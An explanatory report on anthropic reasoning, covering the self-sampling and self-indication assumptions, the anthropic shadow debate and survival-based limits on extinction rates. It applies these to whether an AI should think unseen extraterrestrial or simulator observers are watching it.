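# Anthropic Reasoning and Whether an AI Should Assume It Is Already Being Observed

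## The question and the rules of reasoning it needs

Anthropic reasoning is a branch of probability theory and the philosophy of science that deals with evidence a reasoner could have only by existing at a suitable place and time to collect it. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 but came to regret the name, because the subject concerns observers of any kind, not humans in particular. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Bostrom counts more than thirty "anthropic principles" in the literature, many with several conflicting definitions.

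Physicists have used anthropic reasoning to discuss why the constants of nature appear to suit life, and astronomers use it to estimate how common life is. It is also the basis of a smaller group of arguments for the presence of unseen observers, such as extraterrestrial civilisations or the operators of a simulation. These arguments start from facts the reasoner already has: that it exists, that its world has survived, that it seems to live early, and that the sky looks empty.

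Suppose a new and very capable AI has searched the astronomical data and found no sign of anyone beyond Earth. What credence (the probability a reasoner assigns to a claim) should it give to the claim that someone out there is watching it? This question excludes monitoring by its developers, who may well be watching, because the AI can learn about that from ordinary evidence. The answer has some practical importance because several authors hold that an advanced AI should act as if unseen others were watching.

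### Observers, watchers and three separate steps

In this report, an observer is anyone who can have evidence and reason from it. An observer need not be conscious or biological. A watcher is an unseen observer who is observing the reasoner. Most observers are not watchers. An astronomer in a galaxy 100 million light-years away who points a telescope at the Milky Way tonight receives light that left it 100 million years ago, and can learn nothing from that light about an AI on Earth. The operators of a simulation could presumably inspect anything inside it, but they might never look at the reasoner.

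The route from an empty sky to a watcher who matters therefore has three steps. Others must exist. They must be able to observe this place, and do so. And they must respond to what they see, for a watcher who never does anything makes no difference to what happens here. The probability of the whole is a product:

P(others exist, watch and respond) = P(others exist) × P(they watch, if they exist) × P(they respond, if they watch)

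Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) call this the chain-product rule in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Its best-known use in astronomy is the Drake equation, which multiplies fractions such as the share of planets that host life and the share of those that eventually release detectable signs into space.

An example with invented figures shows why the steps need separate treatment. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that others exist, a 2% chance that they are watching if they exist, and a 10% chance that they respond if they are watching. Its credence in a watcher is then 1%, and its credence in a responsive watcher is 0.1%. Most anthropic arguments bear on existence, and an argument that only made the existence of others certain would just double those two credences. The same evidence can also raise one probability and lower another. An empty sky is a reason to expect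 fewer neighbours, but also a reason to think that any neighbours there are keep out of sight.

### What a net can and cannot catch

An observation selection effect is a link between what there is to observe and whether anyone is there to observe it. In the standard illustration, which comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, someone uses a net with six-inch holes and catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. The catch doesn't show whether the pond holds smaller fish, because the net would have let them through.

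Bostrom's primer gives a version with aliens in place of fish. If we could communicate by telepathy with every intelligent being in the cosmos and asked each whether intelligent life had evolved on their planet, all of them would answer yes. Their agreement would not be evidence about how easily intelligent life evolves, because the survey could reach only planets where it had evolved. The number of replies could be evidence, however. The same selection effect applies to our own observation that intelligent life evolved on Earth.

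In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) uses the fishing net to argue that even when evidence could not have turned out otherwise, the reason it could not may be informative. His angler, Sarah, knows that her net has big holes and that she has caught only big fish. Once she knows about the holes, the catch adds nothing. But suppose she also knows that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then six-inch holes are good evidence that the pond contains no small fish, since a designer who knew of small fish would have used a finer mesh. Without knowing about the design, she would learn almost nothing about small fish, although she could not have caught one in either case. What she should believe therefore depends on her total evidence, including what she knows about why the net has big holes.

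Thomas adds that the original example works only if Sarah knows the size of the holes. If she has no idea how big they are, catching only big fish is evidence against there being small ones, though weaker evidence than the same catch with a fine net. A selection effect can cancel the force of an observation only if it is part of the reasoner's evidence.

This is the main point in dispute over the anthropic shadow, the set of past catastrophes that no one could find in their own history because such catastrophes would have left no observers.

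### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. For two rival hypotheses A and B, and evidence E, the rule in odds form is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Evidence therefore favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and if the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same.

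Let A be "the pond has no small fish" and B be "the pond has many". With the ordinary net, whose holes she knows about, Sarah was certain to catch only big fish under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds don't change. For the designed net, suppose the maker would choose six-inch holes with probability 0.95 under A and 0.05 under B. The ratio is then 19, so the hole size alone should move Sarah from even odds to 95% confidence that there are no small fish.

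The same rule applies to hidden watchers. A silent sky is consistent with their presence, but to judge whether it is evidence for them, we have to compare how well the silence fits their presence with how well it fits their absence.

### Two worlds, one of 10 people and one of 100

Bayes' rule requires likelihoods, which are hard to assign when the evidence is self-locating, meaning that it concerns who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. Two rules for assigning them dominate the literature, and a small example from Thomas shows how they differ.

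There are two possible worlds, initially equally probable. One contains 10 people and the other 100. A man called Jacob exists in both. You know all of this and that you are one of the people, but you have forgotten which. Then you learn that you are Jacob. Should that change your view about which world is real?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which here includes everyone. *Anthropic decision theory (2011)* separates the rule into two parts. You keep the ordinary probability for each world, then spread your credence in that world evenly over the people in it. Your chance of being Jacob is 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one. The likelihood ratio is 10, so learning that you are Jacob moves the odds from 1:1 to 10:1 in favour of the small world, a credence of about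 91%.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your existence as evidence for a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. The large world has ten times as many people, so before you learn your name the odds are 10:1 in its favour. Learning that you are Jacob then favours the small world by the same factor of ten, so the two shifts cancel.

| What you know | Odds under SSA (small : large) | Odds under SIA (small : large) |
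|---|---|---|
| The two worlds are equally probable | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| You exist and are one of the people | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 |
| You are Jacob | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

Whether your existence counts as evidence depends on what could have happened instead. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations (2020)* explains that under SSA, the alternative to your having your evidence is that a different member of the reference class is selected, while under SIA it is that the observer with your evidence does not exist. Your existence is therefore evidence for a world with more people under SIA, because such a world gave you more chances to exist.

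The cancellation is exact only because each world holds one Jacob. If ten people in the large world shared all of your current evidence, against one in the small world, the shares under SSA would be 10 in 100 and 1 in 10, so the odds would remain even. Under SIA the numbers would be 10 and 1, so the odds would be 10:1 for the large world. In general, SSA multiplies a world's prior probability by the share n/N and SIA multiplies it by the number n, where n is how many observers in that world have exactly your evidence and N is the size of the reference class there. The difference matters a good deal to anyone asking whether others exist, because a universe full of civilisations probably contains more reasoners with evidence like ours than a nearly empty one does.

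### Who belongs in the reference class

You can't get an answer from SSA without choosing a reference class, and that choice can change the answer. If 90 of the 100 people in the large world are machine minds and you, being human, leave them out of the class, your chance of being Jacob is then 1/10 in both worlds, and the tenfold shift towards the small world disappears.

Proposals for the reference class vary widely. *Typicality Defended (2007)* argues for the class of all observer-moments, where an observer-moment is everything one observer is aware of at one time. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class (2013)* defines an observer as any conscious agent and holds that the class must include at least everyone whose experience is indistinguishable from one's own. Cosmologists modelling alien expansion have used a much narrower class, made up of civilisations at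 a human stage in galaxies that no ambitious civilisation has yet filled.

The problem is acute for an AI, which must decide whether it is a random member of the AIs, of all thinking things on Earth, or of some larger group. It need not first settle whether it is conscious. Brewer and colleagues point out that one can apply the same reasoning to a rock. The reference class is the set of things that the rock can fairly represent, regardless of whether it has an inner life.

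SIA largely avoids the difficulty, and Neal (2006) shows why in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. SIA weights each world by the number of observers in the class, then divides by that same number to get the chance of being any one of them, so the size of the class cancels out. The class only has to be broad enough to include everyone who could have observed what you observe.

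### Why neither rule has won

Bostrom proposed SSA and built a theory of observation selection effects on it. His main argument is that science needs something like it. In a large enough universe, every possible observation, including mistaken ones, is made by someone, so we cannot distinguish between cosmological theories using only the fact that someone observed a given thing. A theory becomes testable again if it predicts what a typical observer should see, and Bostrom's primer presents SSA as the principle that connects theory to observation in this way.

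The problem with SSA appears when the number of future people depends on a chance event. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, imagines a device that will destroy the world only if a random number generator with a range of 1 to 50 produces 47. The common-sense chance of this is 1 in 50. But if humanity will have a thousand times as many members if the world survives, a person alive today is a thousand times more likely to find themselves this early if the world is about to end. The prior odds of 1:49 become 1000:49, so a reasoner who uses SSA with all humans as the reference class should be about 95% confident that the number will be 47, which is very hard to believe of a fair random number generator. The doomsday argument, which Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie first discussed in print, applies the same arithmetic to humanity's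 actual prospects.

Under SIA the problem disappears because of the cancellation shown in the two-world example. Adelstein credits that point to Kopf, Krtouš and Page, who published it in 1994, and also claims that every alternative to SIA leads to the doomsday argument. The physicist Ken Olum has also defended SIA. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković reply that his defence fails and that one can reject SIA without accepting the doomsday argument. One way is to exclude future people from the reference class. Adelstein finds that parochial, and it does seem chosen to get the desired answer. But SIA has an awkward consequence too. In the case of the presumptuous philosopher, it makes the philosopher nearly certain of whichever cosmological theory implies more observers, before anyone has done the experiment.

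Other authors accept neither rule as it stands. Neal would have a reasoner condition on the fact that someone with exactly these memories exists, and ignore the further fact that "it is me". Brewer and colleagues object that this still favours universes with larger populations, and they condition on the further fact as well. Suppose each of N people has a tiny probability ε of matching a reasoner, Alice, in every detail. The probability that Alice exists is then about Nε, and the probability of picking her at random from the N people, given that she exists, is 1/N. The product is ε, which does not depend on N, so Alice's existence does not by itself favour a crowded universe.

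Alice does learn about proportions. If she was born in Wales and started with no idea how its population compares with that of the United States, her credence that Wales has more people rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Brewer and colleagues also claim that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question, but they support this with intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory to later work.

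Adlam (2024) takes a more sceptical view in *Against Self-Location*. She argues that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign purely self-locating credences, and that from a practical point of view they only encode the reasoner's goals. If she is right, reason alone cannot compel Jacob to any particular answer about which world he is in.

Thomas proposes that, while the dispute lasts, people in normal situations should match their credence to the known chances and not worry much about what someone with no idea who or when they are ought to think. This seems right for the random number generator, where everyone knows the chance is 1 in 50. It helps less with the number of civilisations in the universe, because nobody knows the relevant chances and the number of observers is itself in question. For that question, an AI would have to work out its credence under each rule and see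 how much the answers differ.

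## The anthropic shadow: whether survival hides past danger

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years is not safe evidence that events capable of wiping it out are rare. Nobody can find a fatal catastrophe in their own past, an effect the paper calls the anthropic shadow. It concludes that estimates of the deadliest risks based on the historical record will therefore be systematically too low. How rare these events are bears on unseen observers in two ways. Hostile observers are among the things that could have wiped life out, and a galaxy where planets rarely lose their life should contain more observers of every kind.

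If survival does hide past danger, an AI should not treat Earth's quiet past as a sign of safety. Karlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* takes this idea as a premise and extends it to the future, arguing that a war or a bioterror attack may soon set AI development back.

### A chance of one half that looks like one in eleven

The argument rests on a toy model of a single catastrophe, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba, the supervolcano in Sumatra that may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. Let P be the chance that such an eruption happens in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. Without an eruption, survival is certain. The evidence E is that we exist today. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that survivors have an eruption in their past:

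P(eruption | E) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The authors work the case P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 escape an eruption. The other 500 have one, and 50 of those survive it. That makes 550 inhabited planets, of which 50 have an eruption in their past. Survivors should therefore expect to find an eruption 1 time in 11, although the real chance was 1 in 2. The ratio between the two is 5.5, and the authors call it the overconfidence parameter, η:

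η = P / P(eruption | E) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

η gets larger as events become rarer or deadlier. With Q still at 0.1 and P at 0.01, η is about 9.9. As Q approaches 0, η grows without limit, and the paper concludes that past frequencies deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a well-known argument about particle accelerators. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays with far more energy than near-future accelerators could reach have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without ever triggering a collapse of the vacuum. They inferred that such accelerators are safe. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the survival of the Earth and Moon should not reassure us, because a vacuum collapse would leave nobody alive, which makes Q, the probability of surviving one,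 0.

For less extreme hazards, they expect the bias when the event could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, we understand it poorly, and we know its frequency mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit these conditions better than asteroids, because we now estimate the danger from asteroids more from telescope searches than from craters. Astronomers can also count exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have killed us.

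Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already defined the parameter, with the same figures, and used it in a dispute about alien life. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that complex life is very uncommon, argue that Earth had enough catastrophe to make room for new species but not enough to end life. Ćirković replied that we cannot tell from the record whether Earth is exceptional in this respect, since observers can only find a past that allowed them to exist. Catastrophes might be more frequent everywhere than our history suggests, and the universe more hostile to life. He wanted evidence from other planetary systems, such as that of the nearby star Tau Ceti, which may hold about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as ours.

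### Expecting a frequency and estimating a chance

Thomas accepts that 1/11 is the frequency survivors should expect if they know that P is 1/2. He denies that survivors who find a frequency of 1/11 should multiply it by 5.5. His test case, Supervolcano, has one Earthling in each generation until extinction. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack is the nth Earthling, where n is large. He knows Q but not P. He checks the geological record and finds eruptions in a fraction f of the generations, none of them fatal. Thomas concludes that Jack should become confident that P is close to f, just as he would if f were the fraction of heads in a long series of coin flips.

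To see why, write down the probability of everything Jack has found, for a given value p of the unknown chance. If there were k eruptions in n generations, it is:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × Q^k

C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among n generations. The last factor, Q^k, is the chance that life survived all k eruptions. It does not contain p, so it does not affect which value of p Jack should favour. The rest is the formula for coin tosses, which peaks at p = k/n, the observed frequency.

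Jack could learn something about the number of eruptions from his survival if he had not yet counted them, but once he has, his survival is no further evidence about P. Thomas illustrates this with a dog called Gemma, who has a known chance of barking whenever she sees a coin land heads. If Gemma stays quiet through a series of flips, there were probably few heads. But someone who has counted the heads learns nothing further about the coin from Gemma's silence.

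Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes the same point with a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate predicts. They would still be wrong to raise their estimate of the rate to correct for this.

In fact, the more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same structure. There, α is the chance of a disaster on each of N occasions, β is the chance that a disaster is lethal, and the probability that an observer exists and sees k past disasters is:

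C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

The paper assumes uniform priors for α and β. With those priors, the most probable value of α is k/N, with no upward correction for lethality. In the paper's example of two disasters on four occasions, it is 1/2. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but says that the values of α and β among surviving worlds will be strongly biased. They will be, but towards safe worlds, because those tend to survive.

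### Why the two effects cancel

An invented example shows how both calculations can be right. P is 1/2 on 100,000 planets and 1/11 on another 100,000, Q stays at 0.1, and 11 generations pass. The table gives the expected numbers.

| | P = 1/2 | P = 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 : 1 |
| Still inhabited after 11 generations | 139 | 39,104 | 1 : 281 |
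| Still inhabited, with exactly one eruption on record | 54 | 3,855 | 1 : 72 |

Among inhabited planets, the dangerous ones typically have a record of one eruption in 11 generations, and the safer ones only about one in 101. Finding exactly one eruption in 11 generations therefore favours the dangerous planets by about 4 to 1. In general, given survival, the value of P that best predicts a frequency f is f / (Q + (1 − Q)f). For f = 1/11, this gives P = 1/2. This is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe.

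But survival had already favoured the safer planets by 281 to 1. Combining the two effects gives odds of 72 to 1 for the lower rate, exactly the odds a person would get from seeing one head in 11 coin flips. Both effects get stronger over more generations, and the best estimate is still the observed frequency. Thomas argues that the shadow argument commits base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by looking only at a test result and ignoring how common the disease is.

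The same reasoning applies when Q = 0. Jack is then bound to find no eruptions, but Thomas holds that Jack should still be confident that P is close to 0. Zero is probably an underestimate, but only in the way it would be for the chance of heads on a coin that had landed tails 1,000 times in a row. On this reasoning, Hut and Rees were entitled to count the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence that accelerators are safe.

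### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in his past, so his case may still seem different from a coin flipper's. Thomas tests whether this matters by adding Jill, a Martian of the same generation. Mars has no extinction risk, so Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth and could have found that life there had ended. If the shadow were real, she and Jack should reach different estimates of P.

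They can, however, share almost all their evidence. Both know the value of Q, how eruptions work, and Earth's history, including the number of eruptions. Both also know that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian, and each knows "I am either Jack or Jill". The only relevant thing that Jack knows and Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". Whatever the value of P, someone with only the shared evidence could be either Jack or Jill, and Thomas takes these two possibilities to be equally likely. So learning that he is Jack gives him no reason to favour one value of P over another.

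Jack might object that he knew without looking that there had been no fatal eruption. Thomas answers that Jack knows this only because he knows that Earth has an nth generation, which he had to learn from experience, as Jill did. Before learning it, he could not have ruled out being Jill.

The comparison with Jill also helps clarify a common analogy in this debate. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns little about the diet from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had lived to 100, that would be good evidence that it helps. Jill's situation is closer to the second case, because she could study Earth whether or not anyone was still alive there. Jack has the same relevant evidence, so he should draw the same conclusion.

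### The premise that does the work

Thomas's argument depends on his premise that credence should match the known chances. So before seeing the record, a reasoner who supposes that the chance of an eruption is p should give each eruption probability p. Nobody disputes this for an ordinary coin, but it is less obvious for Jack and Jill, because eruptions affect how many people ever live.

The difficulty appears if we imagine them before they know who they are. If an eruption tends to reduce the number of people, then learning who one is can make an eruption more probable, just as learning his name raised Jacob's credence in the smaller world. A reasoner can match credence to chance before learning this or afterwards, but not both. Thomas chooses afterwards, because he thinks it would be unfortunate if we had to work out how each coin flip affects the future population before we could reason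 about it.

Someone who uses SSA with a large reference class may choose to match them beforehand. The doomsday argument then changes the estimate of P, but it does so for Jill as well as Jack, so the change doesn't depend on whether the reasoner's own existence was at stake. Someone who uses SIA can accept Thomas's premise, because the initial weighting toward worlds with more people cancels the shift. A subjective Bayesian, who allows any consistent starting credences, might treat "I am Jack" as more probable on some values of P than on others. Thomas considers that irrational, and adds that it would give no reason to treat Jack differently from Jill.

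These are real disagreements about anthropic reasoning, but none of them by itself gives a reason to multiply Jack's observed frequency by 5.5.

### Surviving a cold war under both rules

A simple model of the Cold War shows that survival is reassuring under SSA too. Suppose there is only one inhabited world. It may be fragile or robust, and it may or may not go through a cold war, with all four combinations equally likely. A cold war causes extinction with probability 99% in a fragile world and 10% in a robust one. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless the war wipes everyone out.

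You have survived a cold war. According to the shadow argument, your credence that the world is fragile should stay at 50%, because if everyone had died, nobody would have been around to notice.

Under SSA, the probability of a fragile world that has survived a cold war is 1/4 × 1%, and for a robust world it is 1/4 × 90%. In both worlds, half of all people live after the war, so living after it does not favour either. The odds are 90 to 1 that the world is robust, so your credence that it is fragile falls to 1.1%.

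Under SIA, your credence that the world is fragile is already down to 43.6% before you know when you live, because fragile worlds contain fewer people on average. When you learn that you live after a cold war, you arrive at the same 90 to 1. The rules agree because every world that is still possible has two billion people in it.

### Planning ahead of the danger

Another objection to shadow reasoning is that no one would choose it in advance. Suppose a coin either always shows 0 or is equally likely to show 0 or 1, and you give each hypothesis 50% credence. Before each flip, you state a probability p that the coin will show 1. If the result is x, your friend receives 1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) units of something valuable, so honest forecasts maximize the expected reward. If the coin shows 1, you die and the game ends, but your friend keeps the reward.

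Suppose the coin has shown 0 seven times. According to the shadow argument, you have learned nothing, because you could not have survived any other result. The coin is still 50% likely to be fair, so your forecast for the next flip is 25%. But if you had to choose a forecast for this situation before the game, you would reason that a fair coin gets you to this point only once in 128 games, while the other coin always does. The forecast with the highest expected reward is 1/258, or about 0.4%, which is also what Bayes' rule gives after seven zeros. Planning to say 25% instead would reduce your friend's expected reward by about 30 units in that round alone.

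The argument generalizes beyond this game. We can replace death with a state in which you go on existing but can do nothing, and leave all the payoffs unchanged. In the new game you never stop existing, so there is no shadow, and the best plan uses ordinary updating. Every plan earns the same reward in both games, so that plan must also be best in the original. A shadow reasoner who could plan ahead would therefore decide to stop reasoning that way, and in this sense the reasoning is reflectively inconsistent.

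This works best for someone who exists before the danger arrives. No one now alive could have planned for the eruption of Toba, and an AI built this decade could not have planned for the Cold War. To cover those cases, we would have to imagine a reasoner choosing a policy before it exists, and it isn't clear what credences such a reasoner should start with.

A long run of improbable escapes is not in itself evidence for the shadow. Suppose that an accelerator failed every time its operators tried to switch it on, each time from a different cause. If the machine would have destroyed the world, we could see only the histories in which it broke down. But a series of chance accidents is just as improbable if the machine is harmless, so the failures do not favour the hypothesis that it is deadly. They do favour hypotheses on which something keeps the machine from working, such as bad maintenance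 or a hidden protector, though the protector would start from a far lower credence. Anyone who came to believe in the protector would expect the next attempt to fail as well, and so would have less reason to fear it. Near misses could therefore in principle be evidence for a watcher who responds, but only after we had ruled out many mundane explanations.

### What a defender has to assume

Crisford looks for assumptions that would make the shadow argument valid. The simplest is that our existence should never surprise us, whatever the rate of catastrophes. In the table of planets, this would mean ignoring the factor of 281 for survival and keeping only the factor of 4 in favour of danger. Jonas Moss defended a similar view in a reply to Crisford, arguing that the right likelihood is the one conditional on survival because we can only see histories in which we survived. Moss later withdrew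 the argument.

Crisford argues against the anthropic shadow with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival tells you nothing about which gun you have, you should be indifferent between keeping it and switching before the second round. But an outsider would bet on the people who plan to keep their gun. They survive both rounds about half the time, while those who plan to switch survive about 1 time in 1,000, because they have to use the dangerous gun once. Similarly, if we knew that one of two planets had many more catastrophes than the other, and ours had a quiet history, moving to the other would be a bad idea.

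The second attempt assumes many inhabited planets. Suppose each planet has one observer per period and lasts at most two periods. After the first period, a catastrophe that kills everyone strikes each planet with probability 50% on one hypothesis and 10% on the other. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the true one applies to every planet. You are alive in the second period. The table shows what your credence in the higher risk should then be.

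| Number of planets and rule | Credence in the 50% risk |
|---|---|
| One planet, SSA with all observers in the reference class | 36% |
| Any number of planets, SIA | 36% |
| Two planets, SSA with all observers in the reference class | 39% |
| Very many planets, SSA with all observers in the reference class | 41% |
| Very many planets, SSA with only second-period observers in the reference class | 50% |

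The rise from 36% to 41% comes from the same reasoning as the doomsday argument. A safer universe has more observers in total, so you are a smaller share of them. Your credence in danger still falls from 50% to 41%, so survival is evidence of safety.

It stays at 50% only in the last case. With very many planets, some are sure to survive on either hypothesis, and if the reference class contains only second-period observers, you were certain to find yourself in the second period. Crisford concludes that a genuine anthropic shadow like this one requires both many inhabited planets and a reference class made up only of observers at the same point in history as you.

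The first condition may well hold, but the second is hard to justify or even to state. The "same point" might mean the same time since the planet formed, since life began or since language appeared, and each choice would pick out different observers on different worlds. The 2010 paper does not specify a reference class. Crisford also notes that Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper, had argued in his book *Anthropic Bias* that anthropic conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they do not depend much on the choice of reference class. Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument partly for that reason, and the shadow argument seems to fail the same test.

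A shadow also requires the unknown risk to be the same on every planet. If half the planets are dangerous and half are safe, most survivors live on the safe ones, and even the narrow reference class gives 36%. Vacuum decay would be a shared risk because it depends on physical law, but supereruptions probably would not be, because their rate depends on each planet's geology.

Even when all these assumptions hold, survival does not change the credence in a hazard that would leave no survivors. An AI that accepted a complete shadow could not take reassurance from Earth's long history, but it would need other evidence to become more confident that a hidden danger exists.

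## What Earth's long survival says about hostile watchers

If Earth's long survival is evidence against anything that could have ended life here, it is evidence against watchers who destroy what they notice. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such watchers would have attacked and how long Earth has been a visible target. Two papers use Earth's actual history to estimate an upper limit on the rate of catastrophes, correcting for observation selection, and one of them lists hostile aliens among its hazards.

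### The date of Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom consider disasters that would permanently sterilise Earth and whose rate does not depend on human activity. Their examples include vacuum collapse, asteroid impacts, nearby exploding stars and "a hostile space-colonizing robot race". Because they accept the shadow argument, they draw their inference from the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, rather than from life's survival.

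Suppose catastrophes sterilise any given region of space at a constant rate, once every τ years on average. The chance that a region is still untouched after t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, most observers should live on planets that formed early, because a late planet needs its region to stay safe for longer. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom take this from simulations that include the build-up of heavy elements and the danger from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. The formation dates that observers find should then follow the distribution:

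f*(t) ∝ f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve after a planet forms, but the calculation doesn't depend on this time, because it contributes a separate factor that is the same for every formation date.

The chance that an observer's planet formed as late as Earth did is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if τ is less than 1.6 billion years, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that a catastrophe of this kind is highly unlikely to end life on Earth in the next billion years.

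The physicist Adrian Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the factor e^(−t/τ) counts danger from the Big Bang onwards, which is right only if a catastrophe would prevent a planet from forming as effectively as it would destroy an existing one. An asteroid can only hit a planet that already exists, and Kent thought hostile robots more likely to colonise finished planets than to wait aeons where one might form. If the danger begins only once the planet exists, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting until observers evolve, so we can't infer the rate of catastrophes from Earth's formation date.

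In a revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date mainly to limit the estimated risk of vacuum collapse, which would destroy a whole region of space. For some other hazards, they point out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of exotic matter in 4.6 billion years. This doesn't limit the risk from hostile watchers who destroy inhabited worlds, because they have no reason to attack uninhabited ones. A limit on that risk has to come from the survival of life itself.

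### The age of our species

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use a much shorter record, but their bound covers all natural causes of extinction together, including unknown ones. They don't discuss watchers, but the same calculation would limit any who exterminated species like ours at a steady rate. Their main figure is the age of *Homo sapiens*, which fossils from Ethiopia put at about 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate μ is constant, the likelihood of surviving for t years is:

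L(μ) = e^(−μt)

If the chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 per year, it would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 87,000. When they count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

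They then correct for the fact that humans could not examine their own record until they had developed abilities such as language, writing and science. Let S be the time this takes and T the lifespan of the species. The corrected likelihood takes it for granted that the species got that far:

L*(μ) = P(T > t | T > S, μ)

If science depends on a chance event with a constant yearly probability, the correction loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two, however improbable the event. This is because species that face a high extinction rate and still develop science must usually do so quickly. Suppose extinction typically takes 1,000 years and the development of science a million. The few species that succeed will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their past will be much shorter than ours.

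But if science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, the corrected likelihood is 1 for every extinction rate, so our record is no evidence about that rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to vary a good deal.

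They add that a machine would need the same correction if its ability to estimate the rate were correlated with the rate. An AI built by humans is in this position, since it could not exist if humanity had died out early.

### What the corrections leave out

Thomas argues that both corrections discard evidence, as the shadow argument does. The formula for L* treats the fact that humans became observers as background, although that fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. We also know more than L* uses, namely that humans have survived until now and that they became observers before now. The likelihood of all this is:

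L**(μ) = P(T ≥ t ≥ S | μ) = P(S ≤ t | T ≥ t) × e^(−μt)

The first factor on the right is the chance that a species this old has developed science by now. For natural risks, this chance does not depend on the extinction rate μ, so it cancels when we compare rates and leaves only the original likelihood. On this view, the limit stays at 1 in 14,000 even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

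The same change strengthens the limit on vacuum collapse. The full evidence includes the fact that no collapse has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. The chance of that is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, and Thomas calculates that it falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's 95% limit was 2.5 billion years, so their attempt to avoid bias gave a weaker limit than the evidence supports.

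### How long Earth's life has been visible

To apply the survival formula to watchers, we need to know when they could first have seen that Earth was inhabited. Astronomers look for biosignatures, which are substances or patterns that only a living thing would produce. Life has existed on Earth for at least 3.5 billion years, but a thriving biosphere does not always leave a visible trace in the atmosphere.

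*False negatives for remote life detection on ocean-bearing planets* (Reinhard, Olson and colleagues, 2017) uses ancient rocks and ocean models to estimate how much oxygen, ozone and methane Earth's air once held. It then calculates the light spectrum a distant telescope would receive.

| Years ago | Oxygen and ozone | Methane |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 to 2.5 billion | Far too little to detect | Probably detectable |
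| 2.2 to 2.0 billion | Possibly detectable | Hard to detect |
| 1.8 to 0.8 billion | Oxygen undetectable, ozone hard to detect | Undetectable |
| Last 500 million | Readily detectable | Hard to detect |

Methane alone is weak evidence of life because geology can produce it too. Finding oxygen with it is much better evidence, since the two gases do not last long together and something must keep replacing them. But the same chemistry makes the pair hard to see. *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO)* (2026), which discusses what a future space telescope should be able to detect, explains that methane lasts only about ten years in today's atmosphere and is present in parts per million.

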